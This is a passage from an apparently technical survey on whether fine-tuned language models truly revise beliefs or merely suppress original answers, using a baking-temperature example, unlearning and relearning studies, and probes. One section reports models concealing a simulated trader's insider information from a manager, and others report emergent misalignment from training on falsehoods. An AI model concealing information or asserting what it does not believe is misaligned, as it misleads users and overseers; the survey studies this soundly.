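The removal results are more valuable because zeroing heads cannot add the name of an invented university to a model. The conflicted models must therefore have kept the first answer while giving the second. Importing content from the other model did no better, so most of the successes in this experiment did not depend on it.

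These models learned both answers in the same round of training, whereas the cake model learned 450°F long after 350°F. The success rates were also much lower for real-world facts, which are closer to the cake claim. Pham and colleagues found fewer heads that specialised in one answer for those facts. Heads that mattered across many conflicts had only modest effects when patched, so a component that hides the cake temperature may play no part in hiding other answers.

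### Where fine-tuned behaviour arises

Locating the effect of fine-tuning can help to separate a late block from a change in how the model understands the question. In *Same Targets, Different Computation*, Zhou (2026) splits a predecessor and a fine-tuned model into early and late layers and runs all four combinations. The test compares the effect of swapping in the fine-tuned late layers when they receive the predecessor's early activations, Δ_P, with the effect when they receive their own model's, Δ_F. The difference,

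C = Δ_F − Δ_P,

measures how much the late change depends on the early one.

Suppose the cake model's late layers shift the log-odds towards 450°F by 8.4 when they follow the predecessor's early layers and by 8.7 when they follow the cake model's own. The difference, C, is only 0.3, so nearly all of the shift occurs without the cake model's early layers. That would fit a block on 350°F near the output, but it would also fit late layers that have learned to produce 450°F and have no 350°F to block.

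Zhou found both kinds of pattern in real models. In a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on mathematics, the late layers worked almost equally well with either model's early activations. In several versions trained to follow instructions, the late layers depended heavily on their own model's early activations. In a controlled experiment, two fine-tuned copies learned identical answers, but one received format instructions in ordinary language and the other in invented codes. The codes increased C by 5.56 in Qwen3-4B and 4.18 in Llama-3.1-8B. Two cake models could therefore learn to give the same 450°F answer through different internal changes.

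Fine-tuning can also act through the way a model reads its prompt. For each token it reads, a model stores numbers called keys and values, which it uses to retrieve information when processing later tokens. Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, swapped these numbers between fine-tuned models and their predecessors on 12 tasks. Given the fine-tuned model's numbers, the predecessor generally adopted its conventions, such as always replying in German, and to a substantial degree its dispositions, such as giving harmful advice. Swapping in the predecessor's numbers mostly removed these behaviours from the fine-tuned model. Capabilities, such as converting requests into structured records, depended mainly on the weights used to write the answer.

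None of the experiment's tasks replaced a well-known fact, so it is unclear which pattern the cake model would follow. However, much of the effect came from a few tokens that were the same in every training example, including some in the system prompt, which suggests a test. The model processes text from left to right, so the keys and values of the system prompt tokens cannot contain information about the user's question, which comes later. If replacing only those keys and values restored 350°F, the patch could not have imported an answer to the question. It would more likely have switched off a general habit or role, or removed a cue that the block needed.

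Finding an important activation doesn't show where fine-tuning changed the model. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that a component may only pass on or amplify a signal from earlier layers. They therefore replace a component's weights instead of its activations and calculate recovery in the same way. This is better for locating the change, but weights copied from a predecessor model can bring in its knowledge, just as activations can.

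### When an intervention misleads

Patching can put a model into a state it would never reach by itself. When Loos and Eberle made fine-tuned models use the predecessor's stored numbers throughout one task, 17% to 41% of the outputs collapsed into repetition. Setting a component's output to zero can be just as unnatural, since its usual output may be far from zero. Replacing the output with its average on ordinary text is milder. If the altered cake model also gets bread and biscuits wrong, we can conclude little from its answer about cakes.

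An intervention may also activate a dormant pathway, one that could produce the answer but plays no part in normal runs. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) found an example in a small model. Patching the attention part of the model's second layer was enough to restore correct answers on a copying task. The model did not need that pathway in normal runs because the first layer had already written the answer. A dormant pathway to 350°F would mean that the cake model retained the information, but not that it was still computing 350°F and suppressing it.

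A model that answers 350°F once the component is removed may not treat that figure as correct, since a revised model may fall back on a figure it remembers as common advice. Researchers can check by repeating the indirect tests with the component removed. If the model now writes 350°F into oven programs and rejects 450°F in recipes, the removal has restored much more than recall of the figure.

When a model has several routes to the same answer, removing one may change nothing. Loos and Eberle found that Llama's step-by-step reasoning could come from either the stored prompt or the fine-tuned weights, so it persisted when one of them was removed. SDF may also create several routes to 450°F, so failing to restore the original answer by removing one is weak evidence of revision. Removing many components together might help, but the more of the fine-tuning a researcher removes, the closer the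 test comes to running the predecessor.

### What would make suppression deceptive

Even a clear release of 350°F would not show that the model was trying to mislead anyone. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, defines deceit as misrepresenting what a system knows with the intent both to mislead a recipient and to achieve an objective. The paper identifies four things that researchers need to establish before drawing stronger conclusions from a false answer:

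1. The model already had the information or had made the choice. A later report does not prove this. When told to choose secretly from ten numbered options, two models gave answers spread across all ten when asked afterwards. When the prompt had fixed a choice, they put about 99.9% of the probability on it.
2. The model preferred the false answer. Software that picks words at random can select a falsehood that the model considered less likely than the truth.
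3. The advantage of misleading the recipient contributed to that preference. A model may favour a falsehood simply because it is wrong.
4. The strategy came from the model, if that is the claim. A prompt or training data may have supplied it.

Shkolnikov tested the third point with a simulated trader that had used inside information. Gemma 4 26B's preference for concealing this was 33 percentage points higher when the trader's manager did not already know, and Qwen 3.6 27B's was 13 points higher. The effect was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen when the question was worded positively, but 8 points and 1 point when it was worded negatively. Telling the models exactly how to conceal the source increased concealment by 48 and 24 points more than giving them only a motive, so the motive alone did not produce the same strategy.

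The cake model clearly meets the second condition, because it assigns 450°F a high probability before the software picks a word. A successful release would help establish the first. The third condition separates concealment from plain suppression, and ordinary assertion-level fine-tuning gives the model no advantage from misleading people about cakes. The fourth matters only for the further claim that the model devised the deception itself, which would be hard to defend when its developers trained it to say 450°F.

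Researchers could test the third condition directly by telling the cake model that one user already knows the usual temperature and another does not. They could then measure the component whose removal restores the 350°F answer. If the component is equally active for both users, it probably responds to the topic. If it is active mainly for the user who can still be misled, and becomes more active when the model would benefit from misleading that user, concealment becomes a serious possibility.

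## How quickly the original answer is relearned

Unlike prefills and removing components, which can bring back an original answer without further training, relearning tests train the fine-tuned model again and measure how much training it needs before it gives that answer. A model that has kept the answer should relearn it faster, but several other things also affect the speed. Further training also changes the weights, so it effectively produces a new model instead of probing the old one, as Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*.

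### Relearning savings

The usual measure compares two models that train on the same text with the same settings:

savings = 1 − (steps to relearn / steps for a model that never knew the answer).

The count of training steps stops when the model reaches a fixed target, such as answering 350°F to 90% of test questions. The comparison model must also have been trained on 450°F. The invented figures below show what might happen if the comparison model needs 200 steps.

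| Model | Steps to learn 350°F from recipes that state it | Savings | Answers of 350°F after training on other corrected facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never learned 350°F | 200 | 0 | 3% |
| 350°F retained | 40 | 0.8 | 80% |
| 350°F destroyed | 180 | 0.1 | 5% |
| 350°F retained but made extremely improbable | 240 | −0.2 | 60% |

Savings can be negative, as in the last row. This can happen because fine-tuning may make the original answer so unlikely, as in Kaleem's suppressed models, that the model starts relearning it from a lower probability than a model that never learned it.

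Training on the answer itself gives weak evidence because every model in the table ends up saying 350°F, regardless of what it had learned before. The models differ only in how many steps they take to get there. Deeb and Roger (2024) note in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that researchers usually have no reliable baseline for that number. Without the never-taught copy, we can't tell whether 40 steps is fast. Some methods also make a model harder to fine-tune in general, which slows relearning without removing any information.

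The last column avoids most of this, because the researcher trains the model on the true versions of other facts that the same fine-tuning had changed, and leaves cakes out. If the model starts to answer 350°F, it can't have learned that figure from the new text.

### Fast loss of output, slow loss of representation

How much a model has left to recover depends on how long it was fine-tuned. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured this using an artificial language with a fully known grammar. Each sequence begins as one of 24 symbols. A rule replaces the symbol with a pair of lower-level symbols, further rules replace each of those, and after four rounds there are 16 tokens. The model sees only these tokens. In the main experiment, every symbol has six interchangeable rules at each level, much as "sofa" and "couch" express the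 same idea.

The researchers trained a small language model on this grammar for a million steps. They then deleted three of the six rules for each symbol and continued training on sequences that used only the other three. They tracked two things:

- For output, they let the model write sequences and counted how often it used deleted rules.
- For representation, they swapped one permitted rule in a sequence for a deleted rule with the same meaning, and checked whether the model's activations stayed the same.

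Use of the deleted rules fell from one half to almost nothing at every level, starting with the lowest. Each higher level took about 1.7 times as long as the one below it, which is the square root of the number of rules kept (three). The activations hardly changed during this period. The model could still predict a correct continuation of a context written with deleted rules, although it almost never used those rules in its own output. That ability faded only after orders of magnitude more training, at about the same time as the activations changed.

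The two losses also responded differently to the learning rate, η. The training algorithm, Adam, moves each weight by roughly η at every step, however strong the signal. If the steps keep pushing a weight in one direction, it travels a distance of about ηt in t steps. If the direction varies at random, most of the movement cancels and the distance is about η√t. Travelling a distance d therefore takes

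t = d/η under steady pressure, and t = (d/η)² under random drift.

Across three learning rates, the time it took the model to lose the old output was inversely proportional to the learning rate, and the time it took to lose the representation was inversely proportional to its square. Tripling the learning rate should therefore cut the first time to a third and the second to a ninth. Luo and colleagues conclude that the new data actively suppresses the old output, while accumulated noise in the updates wears away the representation. Two further experiments support this. When they stopped the training loss from pushing down tokens that were already very improbable, the representations faded on the same schedule. When they pulled the weights gently towards their pretrained values, the output changed as fast as before, but the representations lasted longer or survived the whole run.

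Next they took copies from different points in the fine-tuning and trained them on the full grammar again. They counted the steps until deleted rules made up 45% of the rules used, close to the original 50%, and compared this with a model trained from random weights. Copies taken after the output had changed but before the representations faded relearned the upper three levels faster than the new model learned them, with the greatest advantage at the top level. Copies taken after the representations had gone relearned only the top level faster than the new model, and were slower on the other three.

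The lowest level, which governs which tokens can appear side by side, was an exception throughout. A new model learns these rules within very few steps, whereas the fine-tuned model first has to undo the suppression. The fine-tuned model therefore relearned them more slowly than the new model learned them, even while its representations of them were intact. Relearning at every level also began to slow before the representations faded, because continued fine-tuning kept making the deleted rules less probable. Slow relearning is therefore poor evidence that knowledge has gone, especially for a simple association. The link between "cake" and "350" may well be closer to these token pairings than to the higher levels of the grammar.

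These relearning times come from a single run, and the comparison favors the fine-tuned model. A model with random weights has to learn the whole language, including the rules that fine-tuning kept, so some of the fine-tuned model's advantage at the upper levels may be unrelated to the deleted rules.

The natural-language experiment has a better baseline, a model trained only on English. Luo and colleagues trained a model with 34 million parameters on English and French, then continued in English only. French disappeared from its output well before step 100, while its representations of French sentences deteriorated only after that. When they reintroduced French at step 100, the model recovered almost immediately. When they reintroduced it at step 1,000 or later, the model needed nearly as much training as the English-only baseline. That baseline learned French faster than a model starting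 from random weights, so comparing against a random start can inflate savings. The delay between losing the output and losing the representations also appeared with English and Turkish, but only in some cases in two larger models trained to write code in a single formatting style.

Luo and colleagues suggest that many language models with recoverable "forgotten" abilities are between the two timescales. The cake model may be too, but its new answer, 450°F, contradicts the original 350°F, whereas the deleted rules were not replaced with contradictory ones. In another experiment, the researchers replaced all the rules at one level with newly drawn ones. The model first fell back on simpler local patterns and then slowly learned the new rules, but the measurements could not show whether the old ones had survived.

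Two cake models that both answer 450°F could therefore give opposite relearning results only because one was trained for a hundred times as many steps. Anyone who reports savings should also give the length and learning rate of the original fine-tuning.

### Training on facts that leave the answer out

In 2024, Deeb and Roger developed the test in the last column of the table to find out whether unlearning removes information or hides it. They collected facts that don't help in guessing one another, such as the years of major twentieth-century events. Knowing when another event happened doesn't reveal whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. They made Llama 3 8B unlearn all the facts, retrained it on 628 of them and tested it on another 157.

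The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For knowledge from pretraining, it was at least 88% with all three unlearning methods tested. One of those methods resembles assertion-level fine-tuning because it trained the model on statements containing wrong answers. However, it gave several conflicting wrong answers to each question, and it initially lowered accuracy less than the other methods did. Still, the model evidently retained most of the original answers after this training.

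The results were different for facts that the model had learned through fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger taught it the birth years of invented people and applied the same methods. The recovery rate was again high for the method that scrambles activations, but below 35% for the other two, including training on wrong answers. Accuracy must therefore also have been below 35%, close to the 31.2% that a model reached without ever having learned the birthdays. The first version of the experiment had shown recovery here as well, but Roger (2024) explains in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM* that its dataset contained duplicate names with different birthdays, and that the recovery disappeared after this was corrected.

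This complicates the use of invented facts as a control. If a researcher fine-tunes a model on an invented answer and then trains it to contradict that answer, the second round of training may erase the answer, even though the same training would only hide something learned from thousands of recipes. So the cake temperature may still be recoverable even if the invented answer isn't. Mixing the invented facts into pretraining would be safer, but this is only practical with small models.

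The test can detect hidden birthdays. In another experiment, Deeb and Roger taught the birthdays to the lower half of the layers and allowed unlearning to change only the upper half. Unlearning reduced accuracy to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays raised it to 83%.

However, the test works only if correcting some facts also undoes whatever hides the rest. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that it could miss facts that are each hidden in a different part of the model. The test also can't be used on a model with only one implanted claim, because there are no other false claims to correct. Researchers would have to implant perhaps 20 unrelated false claims, correct 16 and ask about the other four. The false answers should also follow no pattern. If every implanted temperature were 100°F too high, the corrections could teach the model to subtract 100, and it would answer 350°F without having retained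 the original answer.

In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (June 2026), Suslik, Shafran and Geva adapted the test to compare ways of erasing whole subjects, including baseball, golf and Harry Potter. They retrained each model on paragraphs about the erased subject that left out the answers to the test questions. The table gives average accuracy over 18 subjects for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which scored 84.4% before erasure. Guessing would score 25%. EMBER, the paper's own method, edits the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token as it enters the model.

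| Erasure method | After erasure | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| RMU (scrambles activations) | 22.8% | 70% |
| RMU with EMBER | 22.2% | 47% |
| CRISP (suppresses features linked to the subject) | 36.9% | 76% |
| CRISP with EMBER | 26.9% | 52% |
| SNMF (edits weights linked to the subject) with EMBER | 29.1% | 35% |

The first two rows are the most useful because retraining revealed a difference that the models' answers hadn't shown. Both models were guessing after erasure, but one improved far more than the other when retrained. However, a paragraph about golf has much more in common with a golf question than one birthday has with another, so even a model that had never learned about golf would probably improve. This makes it hard to say how much of the 70% was recovery.

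Low recovery is also ambiguous. If erasure damages the way "golf" enters the model, later layers may still store information about golf but no longer receive the signal needed to use it. Suslik and colleagues note a version of this problem in models that use one table of embeddings both to read tokens and to choose them. EMBER edits only the copy used for reading, so they say someone could in principle undo the erasure by copying the untouched table back.

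### Sentence form and unrelated training

Retraining a model on text that omits the answer can still bring the answer back, for reasons that have little to do with the text's subject. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, tested this with 200 fictitious authors. They made a model unlearn ten of the authors and checked whether it could still supply an author's full name when given a birthplace and date of birth. They then retrained it on one of two sets of questions. The first asked for other facts about the forgotten authors, such as where they were born. The second asked for the full names of different authors, in wording much like the test's.

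After 50 steps of one unlearning method, retraining on questions about the same authors restored none of the forgotten names, even though the questions contained them, but similarly worded questions about other people restored the names within a few updates.

Yoon and colleagues attribute this to the answers' nearly identical opening, "The full name of the author is". Unlearning reduced the probability of that phrase more than the probability of the names. Retraining on any author's name restored the phrase, and the model then produced the forgotten names again. When the researchers reworded the questions in many ways before unlearning, the model had to suppress the names themselves. After 50 steps of this unlearning, retraining on similarly worded questions no longer restored them.

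Earlier work had concluded that the subject of the retraining text mattered most for relearning. Yoon and colleagues found that those experiments had used more training steps for the more relevant texts. With equal steps, even meaningless filler brought back Harry Potter trivia about as well as text on Harry Potter did. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so a single measurement at the end could miss the peak.

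The names that returned must still have been in the model, since the retraining text didn't contain them. The result is mainly a reason to doubt negative findings. If a researcher retrains the cake model on essays about baking and 350°F doesn't return, the essays may have had the wrong form. A better test would use questions such as "What temperature should I roast potatoes at?", alongside questions of the same form on subjects far from cooking. The mechanism may not carry over to the cake model, because training on 450°F keeps the usual phrasing of an answer and changes only the figure.

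Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, studied recovery in two-layer networks small enough that their knowledge can be read from the weights. The networks learned to recognise several clauses, each a set of inputs that must all be on together. The researchers tried three ways of erasing one clause. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training on the clause. The task vector method trains a copy further on the clause and subtracts the resulting change in weights. Distillation trains a network to imitate the original on the other clauses only. The researchers then counted how many passes through the data a network needed to recognise the erased clause 80% of the time.

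| Erasure method | Trained on the erased clause (median passes) | Trained only on other clauses (median passes) | Failed within 60 passes on other clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 37 | 54% |
| Task vector | 10 | 14 | 17% |
| Distillation | 17 | None recovered | 100% |

The distilled network is close to a model that never knew the clause, because it learned new weights without seeing the clause. Against that baseline, the savings when training on the clause are 1 − 7/17, or about 0.6, for gradient ascent and 0.4 for the task vector, which is a difference of degree. Training on the other clauses alone separates the networks much more clearly, because many of the gradient-ascent and task-vector networks recovered and the distilled ones never did.

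Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, found the same contrast in image classifiers. Accuracy on forgotten images rose from about 50% to nearly 100% after training only on other images, but stayed at 50% in a model that had never been trained on the forgotten ones.

Kodama and colleagues also found that the weights moved during recovery almost entirely along the line that erasure had followed, so random disturbance is an unlikely explanation. They suggest that the clauses share features, so improving recognition of one restores what the others need. These networks are much simpler than a language model, but they show that training on unrelated material can undo a small change without any further information about what was lost.

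### What fast recovery shows

The most natural explanation for fast recovery is that the model still stores the original answer. The evidence for this is strong when the retraining text leaves the answer out, a copy of the model that was never taught the answer doesn't improve with the same retraining, and the answer is too specific to guess. A birth year is harder to guess than a cake's baking temperature, because 350°F is a likely guess for almost anything baked.

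A model may also relearn an answer quickly because it still knows related facts. A reader of Roger's post imagined removing exactly what a model knows about Harry Potter and nothing else. The remaining knowledge could constrain the missing facts so closely that a little new text would restore them. A reply argued that this would itself be a risk, since someone could use the remaining knowledge to work out what was removed. That is a good answer for anyone trying to remove dangerous knowledge, but it doesn't settle what a model believes. A cake model might know how long cakes take to bake, how quickly sugar browns and what temperature suits biscuits. Even with 350°F removed, it could settle on that figure after very few examples. The never-taught copy controls for this only if it has the same surrounding knowledge.

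Finally, fine-tuning may have changed the weights so little that the change is easy to reverse. Deeb and Roger suspect that this is why their fine-tuned birthdays were so easy to remove. With LoRA, retraining only has to cancel the effect of the added matrices to restore what the model learned about 350°F from recipes.

The model would relearn the original answer quickly even if it had fully revised its belief. Suppose the cake model uses 450°F in every recipe, oven program and argument, and no test finds any sign of 350°F in its behaviour. If a small change to the weights produced all of this, a small change can reverse it, and the savings in relearning will be large. People can also reverse real beliefs quickly. Someone who has accepted that the last train leaves at 11.15 will go back to 11.45 after one look at the timetable, but until then they really believed 11.15 and would have left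 a party early to catch the train.

Belief revision therefore predicts small savings only if training lasted long enough, or changed enough of the model, to wear away both the support for the original answer and any memory of 350°F as common advice. Large savings are good evidence that the original answer wasn't destroyed, but they can't show whether the model was suppressing 350°F or had stopped believing it. Small savings are only weak evidence of revision or destruction, since strong suppression of a simple association can also slow relearning.

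## When the tests disagree about one model

A fine-tuned model can pass one test for belief revision and fail another. For example, the cake model might defend 450°F in a debate while a truth probe still scores 350°F as true. The model may have an in-between belief, or one of the tests may be measuring something other than belief. Several studies have run more than one test on the same models, and the conflicting results show how hard it is to tell these explanations apart.

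### Models trained on increasingly wrong answers

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues wanted to know whether training a model against its own knowledge makes it misaligned. Before the single-fact experiment described earlier, they ran one on school mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. They had a model write wrong answers to a fixed set of questions and then rewrite them three times, making them worse each time. Another model rated how wrong each answer was, and the researchers sorted the answers into five levels. For example, when the question was where to go to see the Eiffel Tower, the answer was Madrid at the first level, London at the third and the Gulf of Mexico, where the tower was supposedly floating, at the fifth.

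They fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3.6-27B on each level in each subject, and trained control copies on correct answers. They then took three measurements using questions that were not in the training data.

- They let each copy answer freely and rated how wrong its answers were.
- They offered six options, the true answer and one wrong answer from each level, and recorded the probability of each. They rotated the options through the letters A to F, so a preference for one letter could not affect the result.
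- They measured how well a truth probe separated true answers from wrong answers of each level.

The free answers were about as wrong as the training data, but the multiple-choice probabilities still favoured the true answer. Before fine-tuning, the probe separated the worst answers from true ones most easily. After fine-tuning, the worse the training answers were, the less clearly it separated answers of that level from true ones. A copy trained at the fifth level might therefore write that the Eiffel Tower is in the Gulf of Mexico but still give Paris a higher probability in a multiple-choice question, while the probe gave the two answers similar scores.

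The multiple-choice result is good evidence that the copies kept much of what they knew. Training had never given them particular false answers to adopt for the new questions. They had most likely learned a general habit of answering wrongly, which is closer to suppression than to belief revision. But they were trained on short written answers, and the habit may not have extended to choosing a letter. The result therefore doesn't show that a copy represented the right answer as correct while writing a wrong one. The probe might have shown that, but its scores moved in the other direction, possibly because they depended partly on what the copy was likely to say.

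The copies trained on worse answers were also more misaligned. In mathematics, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the mildest level to more than 60% at the worst. In every subject, the less the original model had believed the training answers, the more misaligned the fine-tuned copy became. The correlations were above 0.8 on one set of questions and above 0.7 on another.

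### One false fact at a time

In the second experiment, the researchers trained each copy on a single falsehood, such as that Britain voted to remain in the European Union in 2016. For each fact, they wrote 120 questions that assumed neither version of events, then generated two sets of false answers. The instructed set came from a model told to assert the falsehood and never admit it was false, and the immersive set came from a model given a description of a world where it was true. They deleted both prompts before fine-tuning, so the two kinds of copy differed only in the answers they were trained on.

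They measured how much of the original belief survived with a normalized probe margin:

M = (mean score of true statements − mean score of false statements) / s,

where s is the standard deviation of the probe's scores on unrelated prompts. Dividing by s makes the margin comparable across facts. If statements supporting 350°F scored 1.2 on average, statements supporting 450°F scored −0.3 and s was 1.5, the margin would be 1.0. A margin of zero or below means that the false version scores at least as well as the true one.

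The correlations with misalignment reported earlier, 0.96 and 0.77 for the copies trained on instructed answers, use this margin. Training on immersive answers left most copies with margins below zero, and it caused less misalignment than training on instructed answers for 11 of the 12 facts. The exception was a falsehood about mitochondria, for which the two copies were equally misaligned on one of the two sets of questions.

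### What the link with misalignment supports

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues plausibly suggest that models become misaligned because they assert things they do not fully believe, but they use different evidence for retained belief in their two experiments. In the first, the multiple-choice probabilities show that the model kept the truth, while the probe shows wrong answers becoming harder to separate from the truth. In the second, they use the probe to measure how much of the truth the model kept. By that measure, the copies trained on the worst answers in the first experiment would seem to have kept the least of the truth. Under the hypothesis, they should then have been the least misaligned, but they were the most misaligned.

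The two results can both be true, because the first experiment used the probe on many unrelated answers and the second used it on one repeated claim. But the disagreement means that neither measure has been shown to track retained belief in both settings. Asking multiple-choice questions about the 12 facts would be a simple check.

The correlations also come from only 12 facts, so a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.35 to 0.93. The facts may also differ in how well the model learned them before fine-tuning. A well-learned fact may keep a large margin and also need a more disruptive change to the weights before the model will contradict it. That disruption could cause misalignment whatever the model still believed.

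Comparing instructed and immersive answers to the same question avoids this problem but introduces another, because the texts differ. Copies with the same margin were less misaligned after immersive training, so the text must have had an effect that the margin doesn't capture. The researchers found a possible explanation by comparing the training answers with directions in the original model's activations that represent personality traits. The instructed answers scored higher for sycophancy on all seven facts examined. In the first experiment, worse answers scored higher for dishonesty and overconfidence even before fine-tuning. A model might therefore become misaligned by imitating an unreliable or overly compliant writer.

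The copy trained on a falsehood about Pluto was an exception to the pattern because it was more misaligned than its margin predicted. The paper's correlation of 0.96 appears to exclude Pluto, as does its figure of 0.80 for immersive training. One exception doesn't refute the pattern, but it shows why misalignment can't serve as a test of belief. Anyone who used it that way would have concluded that the Pluto copy retained more of the truth than the probe detected.

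A better test of the causal claim would change the belief without changing the training text. Researchers could shift a copy's activations along the truth direction until its margin fell below zero, then check whether it also became less misaligned. The study also didn't test SDF. Like synthetic documents, immersive answers describe a consistent world, but they are still answers to questions, so the results may not apply to a cake model trained on recipes and textbooks.

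### Personas, character training and emergent misalignment

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (June 2026) makes the most direct comparison of probes with behaviour. The researchers gave models the personas of 15 characters from the past, including Charles Darwin and a generic Victorian spiritualist. They then tested false claims that the character would have accepted, such as that an invisible "aether" carries light.

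They compared three kinds of training. Persona fine-tuning used 300 answers written in character. Character training started with a short description of the character's voice and worldview, trained the model to prefer replies that fitted it, and then trained the model on the character's reflections about itself. The third kind used bad medical advice to produce emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour caused by training on narrow harmful material. For those models, the false claims came from subjects other than medicine and included denials of historical atrocities.

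The researchers tested behaviour by putting a false claim in the model's previous answer, then either challenging the claim ("Are you sure? Many experts disagree.") or asking a question whose answer depended on it. On the probe's scale, 0 is the average score of false statements and 1 is the average score of true ones. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training | Shift in probe score | Defended the claim | Reasoned consistently from it |
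|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The columns are not perfectly comparable. The shift for emergent misalignment covers only claims about historical atrocities, while the two behavioural rates cover 13 subjects. The shift for character training was measured at an earlier layer and is how far the character's beliefs rose relative to other falsehoods on the same topics.

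After persona fine-tuning, the tests largely agree. The models spoke convincingly in character, but they usually gave up the character's false beliefs when challenged, and the probe scores hardly changed. Emergent misalignment had a deeper effect, and more training doesn't explain the difference. When the researchers trained separate copies of Llama on 7,049 examples each, the copy trained on Ada Lovelace's persona defended its claims 3.3% of the time and the misaligned copy 45.8% of the time.

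The misaligned models scored higher on every measure, but probes and behaviour still disagreed on some subjects. The models defended falsehoods about neutral facts at high rates, although the probe scores for those falsehoods had barely changed. They seem to have become more willing to defend false statements in general, rather than more stubborn about everything, since they defended true statements only 35% of the time. Their defence of any one claim is therefore weaker evidence that they believed it.

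Character training is the hard case because the trained models' behaviour looks more like belief in particular claims. They defended 62% of the falsehoods that the character would have accepted, but only 13.5% of other falsehoods on the same topics. They also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model. If behaviour were the only evidence, belief revision would be the natural reading.

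The probe evidence depends on how the probe is built. At layer 56, a probe retrained on the new models measured a rise of 0.201 in the character's beliefs relative to other falsehoods, while the original model's probe measured a rise of only 0.04. Keeping the original probe's direction but resetting its 0 and 1 points using the new models gave a rise of 0.39. Character training had rotated the truth direction far from the original and changed the scale, so each version of the probe measured something slightly different.

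The researchers also checked whether the retrained probe was only detecting which claims suited the character's era. When they removed the direction that separates those claims from other falsehoods, 61% of the rise remained. Some of the movement towards truth is therefore probably real, but even the largest estimate is well under half the distance between an average falsehood and an average truth.

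An in-between belief would explain these results, and so would role-play. The system prompt that described the character stayed in place during the tests, so the models may have defended the aether because the prompt told them to be Darwin. Asking the same questions without the prompt would help distinguish these explanations. If the model then rejected the aether, its earlier defense would have been part of the role. If it still defended the aether, role-play would be a weaker explanation, and the low probe scores would point to an in-between belief or a faulty probe.

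The paper argues that probes and behavioural tests support each other, which is true on average. Across 1,800 statements, the persona fine-tuned models defended those that scored one standard deviation below the mean on the probe about 7% of the time, compared with 27% for those one standard deviation above. But the correlation is only 0.21, so the probe score accounts for roughly 4% of the variation in whether a model defended a statement. The misaligned model showed no such relationship. A probe score for one claim, such as the cake temperature, therefore predicts poorly whether the model will defend it.

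### A law of gravity that fails under critique

Two behavioural tests can also conflict. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on an inverse cube law of gravity, for example, and it used the law in physics problems but called it an error when asked to criticise a text.

Suppression is unlikely, since the model used the false law in its calculations instead of only stating it. An in-between belief fits better, but the critique request states that the text contains false beliefs, so a model that accepted the new law might still pick it out as the most surprising statement on the page. The right control is to make the same request about a text that states the correct law. If the model then calls the correct law an error, the request itself is producing the answer.

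The request doesn't always have that effect. When Slocum and colleagues gave it to the model that had learned a false result for the 2022 Kansas abortion vote, the model missed the false result and made a confused remark about when a ban took effect. The false vote result was much more plausible than the gravity law. Measured belief also depends on how a question presents the true and false versions. Open questions and two-option questions gave similar belief rates, but when the researchers put the complete true and false accounts side by side, neither SDF nor prompting produced much belief in the egregious claims.

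The paper describes the gravity case only briefly, and the challenge transcripts it prints all concern Kansas. The gravity case is a clear example of what a split would look like, but it doesn't show how stable this split was.

### Stable splits, noise and measurement error

A profile records a model's answers separately for each context instead of averaging them. For the invented profile below, a researcher wrote eight questions for each context and asked the cake model each one five times. The last column shows how often a control copy, trained on documents supporting 350°F, abandoned that temperature under the same conditions. In the final row, the search result contradicts the answer each model was trained to give.

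| Context | 450°F | 350°F | Neither | Control copy gives up 350°F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 39 of 40 | 0 | 1 | 0 of 40 |
| Oven program | 36 of 40 | 3 | 1 | 1 of 40 |
| Choosing a baking mould | 21 of 40 | 17 | 2 | 2 of 40 |
| Finding the error in a recipe | 5 of 40 | 33 | 2 | 3 of 40 |
| After a contradicting search result | 2 of 40 | 37 | 1 | 36 of 40 |

The change in the model's answers between writing an oven program and finding an error is a good candidate for a stable split. It is far too large to be chance, and the control copy gives the same answer in both contexts. The researcher should still repeat the test with new questions and with a second model trained on the same documents in a different order. If the split disappears in the second model, it was an accident of one training run.

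The search result changes nearly every answer in both copies, so this row mainly measures how readily they defer to a source. Slocum and colleagues found that a full account of the opposite version changed answers most when it was a web page found by a search tool, less when it was in a user's message, and least when it was in the system prompt.

The mould results need to be checked question by question. If the model gives both temperatures about equally often on each of the eight questions, it is inconsistent from one attempt to the next. If it always answers 450°F on four questions and 350°F on the other four, it has a stable split, which was hidden by grouping all eight under one context label. Asking one question 40 times could not have distinguished these two cases.

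Repeating a test reduces random noise but not bias in the test itself. The order of the options is a common source of bias. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) found that reversing the answer options made most models' answers to tests of sexism, racism and morality noticeably less consistent. If the cake model tends to pick whichever temperature comes last, asking the question a thousand times in the same order will make the biased result look more reliable.

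The scoring rule can cause a similar problem. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, the prompt-conditioned model showed almost no internal sign of disbelief but did worse than ordinary SDF models when users pushed back. The push-back test counts a claim as held only if the model asserts it at the start and again after two rebuttals. A model that asserts a claim 90% of the time and keeps it in half of those cases scores 45%. A model that asserts the claim half the time and keeps it in 90% of those cases gets the same score, even though it gives way much less easily. Reporting the two stages separately would show whether the conflict with the internal measure comes from weak resistance to pressure.

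### Combining the results

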